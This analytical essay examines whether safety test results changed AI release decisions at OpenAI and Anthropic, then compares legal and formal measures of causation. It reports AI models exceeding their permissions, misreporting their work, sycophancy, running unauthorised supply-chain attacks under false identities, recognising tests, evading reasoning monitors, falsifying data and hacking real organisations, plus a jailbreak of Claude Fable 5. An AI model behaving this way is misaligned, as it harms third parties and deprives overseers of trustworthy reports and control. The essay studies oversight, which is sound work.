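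In a later price list, OpenAI compares the prices of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model from the cancelled generation, so customers could evidently buy GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI might have withheld both GPT-6.1 models if political pressure had been the only reason. Its decision to sell Sol but withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that something about Astra itself mattered, though a cheaper model would also have attracted less scrutiny.

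Without the test result, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, or a few weeks later because of the incidents. The incidents would explain a delay better than they explain OpenAI's decision to abandon this version and release a different one.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

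OpenAI changed how it trains and tests its systems, as well as the model itself. It resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and tests. These steps respond more directly to the summer's incidents than to a fault in one model.

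Some changes in the model's behaviour relate more closely to Jain's complaint. According to OpenAI's developer guide, described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree when it isn't clear what the user wants. Developers who want fewer interruptions can tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and stop only for a large change of scope, a blockage or a decision that belongs to the user. The guide also recommends a check before any destructive action. This looks like an attempt to manage the trade-off between continuing with a task and asking permission, but OpenAI hasn't said that the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra led to it.

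The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't settle whether it passed where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was two months older and already on sale. OpenAI finds similar performance on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve long tasks with tools, which suggests that alignment had not declined generally. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that Jain had named in September. It may still have reported problems better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have no figures for that comparison.

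OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores from a newer model should be read as a decline, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That may be too strong for any single test, but these findings gave OpenAI less reason to trust a good score in November than it had in September.

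Pressure to launch had grown too. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, had postponed its own stock market listing, and released the model days before Anthropic's. These circumstances don't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, but they make it unfortunate that nobody outside the company knows what the standard was.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

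*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several decisions at Anthropic that news reports soon confused. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

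Only the release pause is based on a stated test finding. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing of the classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The finding concerns a safeguard rather than a model's ability, so Anthropic can improve the classifiers and test them again.

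The pretraining delay can't have resulted from testing the delayed model, which doesn't exist yet. Tests on existing models may have influenced the decision, but Amodei didn't name any that did. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights better and raise its standards for alignment. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

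CyberScoop merged Anthropic's release pause with its pretraining delay, describing a six-week delay to the public release of the company's latest model. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also describes the release of a new Claude as postponed until January, although the article later explains that the date refers to pretraining. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* distinguish the two decisions. Merging them wrongly implies that Amodei set an end date for the release pause and that a test finding led to the pretraining delay.

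Outsiders can't verify any of the original dates. Anthropic had not announced a November start for pretraining, so it could present a technical delay as one made for safety. The release pause is even harder to check, because Amodei didn't name the postponed models, give their launch dates or report a score for the classifiers. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Those releases are consistent with a pause that began recently, but they also mean that customers may not have noticed one.

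The announcement also served other purposes. Amodei presents the company's actions as showing that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and he argues that rivals copy responsible practices when those practices attract staff and customers. If he is right, a delay is worth announcing even if no test required it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors did not mind, though share prices move for many reasons.

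There are also reasons to believe Amodei. Anthropic's shares had been trading since 19 November, and investors can sue a listed company whose chief executive makes false statements that affect its value. A six-week delay also matters when, as he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

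Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to develop their successors. The wait applies whatever the tests find, but it gives testers two weeks in which a result could still change what the company does.

### How far each case depends on the company's account

The last column of the table is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Case | Original plan, and how outsiders know it | Result given as a reason | Likely decision without the result |
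|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections probably needed; Anthropic had said so three months earlier | Dangerous help with biology not ruled out | The same safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Launch in mid-July 2025; reported in the press before the delay | Model stayed below High even after hostile training | The same release, up to three weeks earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Found serious flaws in major software | General release some months earlier |
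| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Critical hacking ability | Launch with looser limits on hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch in October 2026; reported with the cancellation | Exceeded its permissions and reported poorly on its work | Release in October or soon after |
| Anthropic's release pause | Unknown | Misuse classifiers too weak | Earlier launches of unnamed models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start in November 2026; disclosed with the delay | None stated | The same delay |

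In these cases, testing affected when and on what terms customers got a model more than whether they got comparable abilities at all. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within two months, and Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available after about four months. Such delays can still prevent harm if defenders use the time to fix software or the company uses it to build better filters.

In every case, the developer made the decision and supplied most of the evidence that test results had influenced it. Outside confirmation is strongest for what the models could do, as with the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, and weakest for what executives intended. Of these cases, only the open-weight model had a public launch date before its developer announced a delay, and the tests seem to have changed only that date. The results probably changed more for GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview,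 but the public has to rely mostly on each developer's own account.

The companies also wanted people to know about most of these cases. A developer has much more reason to publicise a model it held back for safety than to describe a worrying result it decided to accept.

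## Releases that went ahead despite warnings, or were stopped by something else

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, although some of its testers had felt something was wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some asked it for deeply personal advice.

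OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI reviewed the update with automated tests of how useful the model was and how it behaved in chat. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop releases. Experienced staff also had long conversations with the model, and the company informally called these conversations "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product.

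Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

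The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor way to settle the question. Most people enjoy being agreed with, so a sycophantic model and a good one would probably both have done well. The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem in training.

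The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, and said the launch was "the wrong call". The testers were right about this update, but that isn't enough to show how much weight their next complaint should get. OpenAI's account doesn't show how often expert testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out well. If they feel that half of all updates are slightly off, a company that stopped every time would withhold many harmless ones.

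The good scores probably contributed to the release. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users, and without them the executives would have had less evidence to weigh against the testers' unease. If the scores did contribute, the evaluation made the decision worse.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In September 2026, it refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because of a dangerous ability. The new rules call for this sort of decision, so the testers' warning may have affected later models more than the one they were testing, though the connection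 is only a guess.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI predate the sycophancy episode. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

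The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The evaluator METR had longer with o3, at least two weeks.

Neither complaint was an overruled warning. The staff objected to the process, and the reports didn't identify a danger that longer testing would have found. The complaints are better evidence of how easily a warning could have changed the plan. A company that has fixed a launch date and booked a party can still cancel, but the later a bad result arrives, the harder it is to act on. Executives will then proceed despite results that would have delayed a launch with a looser schedule.

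### The British finding on GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding that the model sometimes attacked targets without permission. These were software supply chain attacks, in which the model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project that the target used.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated hacking contests where it had to break into a specified machine. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and most runs opened with a summary of earlier attempts, which had all failed. Another AI model generated the responses to the tested model's actions, so no real system or person was involved. The team ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

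In the most serious runs, Astra chose an open-source project outside the contest, wrote malicious code, created a false identity and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its contribution. Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended when the model used up its budget, often while struggling to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

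Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to attempt the full attack. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the team added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra sent a request for permission in 82% of runs in the same scenarios. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

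Two conditions make the finding less alarming. The institute had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, in order to test the model rather than its safeguards. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the behaviour but doubt that it fully excuses it. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation didn't exist. For example, it once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

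OpenAI had an early version of this result before the launch. In the system card it published on 3 September, it reported that Astra had shown the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The institute then made the simulation more realistic and got the higher figures. If Astra had attacked only because it recognised that a crude simulation was not real, better realism should have lowered the rate. The increase is weak evidence against that explanation, because the institute also changed other parts of its methods.

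The early version did not include the most damaging comparison: on this test, Astra attacked outsiders several times as often as Sol, the model it was replacing. The system card reports that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders but gives no rate for Sol, and it is unknown whether OpenAI had seen one by 3 September.

OpenAI did not explain in the card how much weight it gave to the institute's result. Another worrying finding was that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. Astra was far better than earlier models at following instructions about what to put in that reasoning. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI wrote that it was still confident in a wide release because its alignment tests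 showed Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

That argument relies heavily on tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version, and Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo believed that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had so little time.

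So on launch day OpenAI had one outside evaluator's evidence of unauthorised attacks and another's warning about how to interpret good results, but it also had favourable results from its own tests, its classifiers, and a new system for monitoring customers' use of the model. The launch already included limits on Astra's hacking functions. Releasing the model on this evidence could be defended, but OpenAI had published no standard for what rate of simulated attacks was too high. It wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but didn't say what the limit was.

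The later, higher figures came out on the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also failed to stay within its permissions. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. There may be good reasons for treating the two models differently, since withdrawing a product disrupts customers who already depend on it. But it means that the same warning is less likely to change a decision if it arrives a few weeks after the launch.

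The institute published another result on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router gave the models an easier start than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra had by then been on sale for two weeks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that customers got the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI already rated both models Critical, so the result gave it little reason to reconsider either release. The result had more effect on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which used it to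 urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's citizenship in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

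A test by Amazon seems to have triggered the order. The company's researchers had found prompts that, used one after another, made Fable 5 give out information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary and other senior officials about this. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that those calls came immediately before the order. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon also had conflicting interests, as it was Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider as well as a competitor.

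Both sides accepted that Amazon had got past the safeguards but disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and argued that no model can resist every jailbreak, which is why it also relied on monitoring. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

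Anthropic had evidently launched Fable 5 expecting that someone would find a jailbreak of this kind. Judging by its statements after the order, Anthropic might have repaired the weakness if Amazon had reported the same finding on 8 June, but it would probably still have released the model. The finding stopped the model because it reached people who had the power to stop it and who either tolerated less risk or had other reasons to act. It had one of the largest effects on the market of any test result that year, but it played no part in Anthropic's decision to release the model.

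The episode offers little evidence about pre-deployment evaluation, though some people might count it as a success for testing because a test found a weakness and the model came off the market. It shows only that Anthropic's own tests before the launch either missed this bypass or led the company to accept the risk of one like it. Outsiders can't tell which, because no technical details have been published.

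### When the test itself does the damage

In several cases that came to light in the summer of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents attacked real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's three break-ins followed a configuration error that had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AISI also had an incident in July, in a test it ran 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

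The institute had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had told them which networks they could attack, but OpenAI reports that it hadn't explicitly told them how they could use the internet. The institute named this omission as a possible cause. The researchers also weren't sure when the agents had understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

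Such incidents interrupted work at both companies. OpenAI paused training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and again in September, after further breaches by its agents. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The July test contributed to these pauses in the sense that, if OpenAI had never run it, its agents wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face and the company would have had less reason to pause. But the test was meant to measure hacking skill, and a properly sealed test would have given the company the same scores without the break-in. Those scores alone might not have led to a pause, so the pauses aren't evidence that executives respond to test scores.

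An accident can still provide information that a well-contained test would not. It reveals weak containment, and it shows how a model behaves when real targets are within reach, which is hard to learn from a simulation that the model may recognise. The institute worked through the transcripts and counted 10 such runs out of 122, under conditions it can describe. That count can reasonably be treated as an evaluation result, although nobody designed the test to produce it.

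Earlier incidents affected the Astra launch partly through the tests they inspired. OpenAI built its honeypot test for Astra after the Hugging Face incident, and the British institute based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had carried out during evaluations, some of them the institute's own. Astra never touched OpenAI's honeypot but often attacked in the institute's simulations. The institute cautioned that testers who learn from past incidents may miss new kinds of failure.

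Accidents can also reduce what companies know about their models. Anthropic learned less from outsiders about its next models while its outside hacking evaluations were on hold.

### What stays out of the public record

The public learned about the testers' warning on the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI overruled, only because the model failed while hundreds of millions of people were using it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it published system cards only for big launches. If the model had behaved acceptably, OpenAI would have had no reason to mention the testers' unease.

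Companies are more willing to announce a delay than an overruled warning, which can greatly distort a count of public cases. Suppose tests raise serious warnings about 20 of a company's planned releases. Executives change 5 of the releases and overrule the other 15 warnings. They announce 4 of the changes, and one overruled warning becomes public after the model misbehaves. Early tests also lead the company to abandon 10 other models before planning a release, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

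| Cases counted | Warnings heeded | Warnings overruled | Share heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| All planned releases | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| All planned releases and abandoned models | 15 | 15 | 50% |

The public cases make testing look far more influential than it is, while counting only planned releases understates its influence because it leaves out models abandoned early. The size and even the direction of the error depend on numbers that only the company could have. Its records may also be incomplete, since a team that drops an idea after a bad early test may never write down why.

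Overruled warnings become public in a few ways, each with its own bias. Unhappy staff have more reason than contented staff to talk to journalists, as some did about GPT-4o in 2024. Outside evaluators may publish their findings if their agreements allow it, but they don't know how executives used them. After a visible failure, only the warnings that proved correct come out. For every tester who rightly felt that a model was slightly off, several others may have felt the same about models that caused no trouble, and neither they nor the company has much reason to mention it.

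## Dividing credit among several causes

Even a company's complete records might not show how much a test result contributed to a delay, because the executives may have had several good reasons to delay. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 may be an example. If the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra were each enough to prompt the pause, removing only one of them would not have prevented it, but that wouldn't mean that neither contributed.

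### Where the but-for test fails

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The counterfactual contribution of a test result applies the same idea to a release decision. This approach works well when only one thing could have produced the outcome.

A company may face a bad evaluation result, a recent incident and government pressure at the same time, when any one of them would be enough to make it delay a launch. If it delays, none of the three counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the other two would have led to the delay anyway. The delay is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were present and fewer would have been enough.

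Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe two fires, each big enough to destroy a house. If the fires merge and then burn the house down, both are causes. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the earlier fire is a cause. This second case is preemption, where one cause acts before another can. The but-for test misses the causes in both cases, because if one fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house.

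Preemption can also happen with a release. Say a test finds a serious flaw on Monday and the company cancels Wednesday's launch, unaware that the government was going to order the company to cancel it on Tuesday. The test result stopped the launch and the order never went out, but neither passes the but-for test.

Describing the outcome in more detail can rescue the but-for test. If the company cancelled on Monday but would have cancelled on Tuesday without the result, the result is a but-for cause of the Monday cancellation. Wright and Puppe object that this approach can make anything a cause. For example, if the description of an accident includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the accident as described.

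A detail should count only if it matters for some independent reason. Wright and Puppe say that the exact time of an injury usually doesn't matter in law. Timing often matters in a release decision, because a three-week delay and a three-month delay have different consequences. Considering details separately can also show that they have different causes, as with the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to abandon it.

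Courts disagree about what to do when the but-for test fails. According to Wright and Puppe, a few still apply it and conclude that nothing caused the harm. Many also count something as a cause if it would have been enough to produce the harm without the competing causes. Others ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which Wright and Puppe consider a label for a conclusion the court has not explained.

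*Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) defends the but-for test because looser tests may hold people liable for conduct that was neither necessary for the harm nor sufficient to produce it. Giving credit for a delayed release carries a similar risk, because under a loose enough test every organisation that evaluated the model could claim to have caused the delay.

The law has a separate rule for someone who did cause an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe say that people often confuse this rule, which limits legal responsibility, with the test for causation. Keeping the two questions separate is useful for releases too. Monday's test result did stop the launch, but by Wednesday the public was no safer because of it.

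### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

A company more reluctant to delay might do so only if a bad evaluation result coincides with an incident, government pressure or both. If all three are again present, it delays. The but-for test gives the bad result a score of 1, because the launch would have gone ahead without it. The incident and the pressure each get 0, because removing just one of them would not have changed the decision. The test therefore makes the bad result look like the whole explanation, although the company would have ignored that result on its own.

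*Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) proposes a test that avoids this problem, building on earlier work by the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set", something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it.

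For the reluctant company, the bad result and the incident form one such set, and the bad result and the pressure form another. Each of the three factors is necessary to at least one set, so all three are causes. All three are also causes of the cautious company's delay, because each alone was enough in the circumstances. The test also counts each vote as a cause when a committee needs two votes to act and gets three. No single vote is necessary or sufficient, but each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair.

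In cases of preemption, Wright and Puppe require that every condition in the set actually occurred. The later fire does not count as a cause because its set includes a house still standing when that fire arrives, and the house had already burned down. For the same reason, Tuesday's government order did not stop a launch that the company had cancelled on Monday.

In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) doubt that this test works. They argue that if "sufficient" means only that the laws of nature guarantee the outcome, the test gives wrong answers in some cases of preemption. If it means sufficient to *cause* the outcome, the definition relies on the concept it is supposed to explain. This circularity is not a serious practical problem for release decisions, because the records usually show what the executives knew when they decided.

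Their other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world, in which a complete set of conditions guarantees the outcome. Executives faced with a bad result and an incident are not certain to delay a launch. They might do so four times out of five, and the test has no obvious way to deal with that.

### How many changes would make a factor decisive

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causation with equations that describe how each factor depends on the others. They then ask whether the outcome depends on a factor, either in the actual situation or after certain changes to it. The reluctant company's delay didn't depend on the incident in the actual situation, but it would have if there had been no government pressure, so the incident was a cause. The changes must leave alone the process that actually produced the outcome.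 Otherwise, a fire that arrived too late to affect the outcome would count as a cause.

This gives a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number. They find the smallest number of changes, k, that would make the outcome depend on a factor, and define:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

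At the reluctant company, the bad result gets 1 because removing it alone would have prevented the delay. The incident and the government pressure each get 1/2 because either would have been decisive if the other had been absent. At the cautious company, each of the three factors gets 1/3 because it would have been decisive only if the other two had been absent.

These numbers add up to 2 for the reluctant company and to 6 for the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of the credit. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, which is a reason to use it to describe ordinary judgements.

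However, the measure counts changes regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of one person who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote. If people may split their votes, the small voter becomes decisive after one change, in which the large voter splits 500–500. The small voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. In the same way, an official's minor complaint could get too much credit for a delay.

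The choice of equations can matter even more. Suppose the incident at the reluctant company led to the government pressure. Without the incident, there would have been no pressure and the launch would have gone ahead, so the incident's but-for score rises from 0 to 1, even though the same events happened. An incident can also influence a decision by prompting a test, as the Hugging Face break-in did when it led OpenAI to build the honeypot test for Astra.

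Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, acknowledge that this dependence makes judgements of actual causation subjective. Two people who agree on every fact in a system card could still disagree about what caused the release decision.

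Chockler and Halpern also consider what someone knew before acting. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what they knew.

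The same calculation can measure expected credit. Suppose an evaluator is about to report a bad result to the cautious company and thinks an incident and government pressure are independent, each with a probability of 1/2. The result's degree of responsibility will be 1 if neither occurs, 1/2 if one does and 1/3 if both do. Its expected degree of responsibility is therefore 7/12, or about 0.58.

People's degree of blame depends a lot on whether we consider what they knew or what they should have known. Executives who never read a warning have a low degree of blame by the first standard, but perhaps a high one by the second.

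### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Outsiders may not know which causes were present. In 1999 Judea Pearl defined three probabilities that can help. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, later worked out how closely data can pin them down. For a possible cause and an outcome:

Probability of necessity = the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred

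Probability of sufficiency = the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred

Probability of necessity and sufficiency = the probability that the outcome would happen with the cause and would not happen without it

If we know that all three factors were present at the reluctant company, the probabilities of necessity are 1, 0 and 0, as in the but-for test. Now suppose we know the company's rule but not which factors were present, and each factor occurs before half of all launches, independently of the others. We learn that there was an incident and that the company delayed. There must also have been a bad result, and the incident was necessary for the delay only if there was no government pressure. The incident's probability of necessity is therefore 1/2. The table gives the other values, calculated the same way.

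| Company and factor | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant company, bad result | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Reluctant company, incident or pressure (each) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Cautious company, any factor | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

At the cautious company, a bad evaluation result is always enough to cause a delay but is necessary only a quarter of the time. The claims "the evaluation would have stopped the launch" and "the launch would have stopped anyway" may therefore both be right, because the first is about sufficiency and the second is about necessity.

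The table relies on knowing each company's rule. If we had only records of past launches, we could calculate much less. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the limits for the probability of both necessity and sufficiency:

0 ≤ probability of both ≤ P(cause and outcome) + P(no cause and no outcome)

At the reluctant company, a quarter of launches would have both an incident and a delay, and three-eighths would have neither. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5/8, the sum of those two shares. The lower limit is always 0 because some hidden factor might explain the whole pattern.

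Suppose we could also find out how often the company would delay if it always had an incident (1/2) and if it never did (1/4). The formulas in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) would then narrow the range to between 1/4 and 1/2. If we also assume that an incident never prevents a delay, the probability is exactly 1/4, the correct value. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that reliable knowledge of part of the causal structure can also narrow such ranges. But a developer has few comparable launches, and nobody can arrange incidents at random to see how executives respond.

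### The Shapley value

None of these measures divides a fixed amount of credit. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does. Imagine that the causes arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for whatever changes when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of a cause = average of (outcome with the cause and everything before it − outcome with only what came before it)

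Count a delay as 1 and no delay as 0. At the reluctant company, the credit goes to the factor whose arrival completes the case for delay:

| Order of arrival | Factor that brings about the delay |
|---|---|
| Bad result, incident, pressure | Incident |
| Bad result, pressure, incident | Pressure |
| Incident, bad result, pressure | Bad result |
| Incident, pressure, bad result | Bad result |
| Pressure, bad result, incident | Bad result |
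| Pressure, incident, bad result | Bad result |

The bad result brings about the delay in four orders out of six, so it gets 2/3. The incident and the pressure get 1/6 each. At the cautious company, whichever factor arrives first brings about the delay, so each gets 1/3. These are the results for both companies when all three factors are present:

| Measure | Reluctant company: bad result | Reluctant company: incident | Reluctant company: pressure | Cautious company: each factor |
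|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NESS test | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Actual causation | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value is the only method of sharing credit that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who make the same difference to every combination of the others get equal shares. A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. If two projects have separate values, a contributor's share of the combined value is the sum of that contributor's shares of each.

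### Funding decisions and shares of praise

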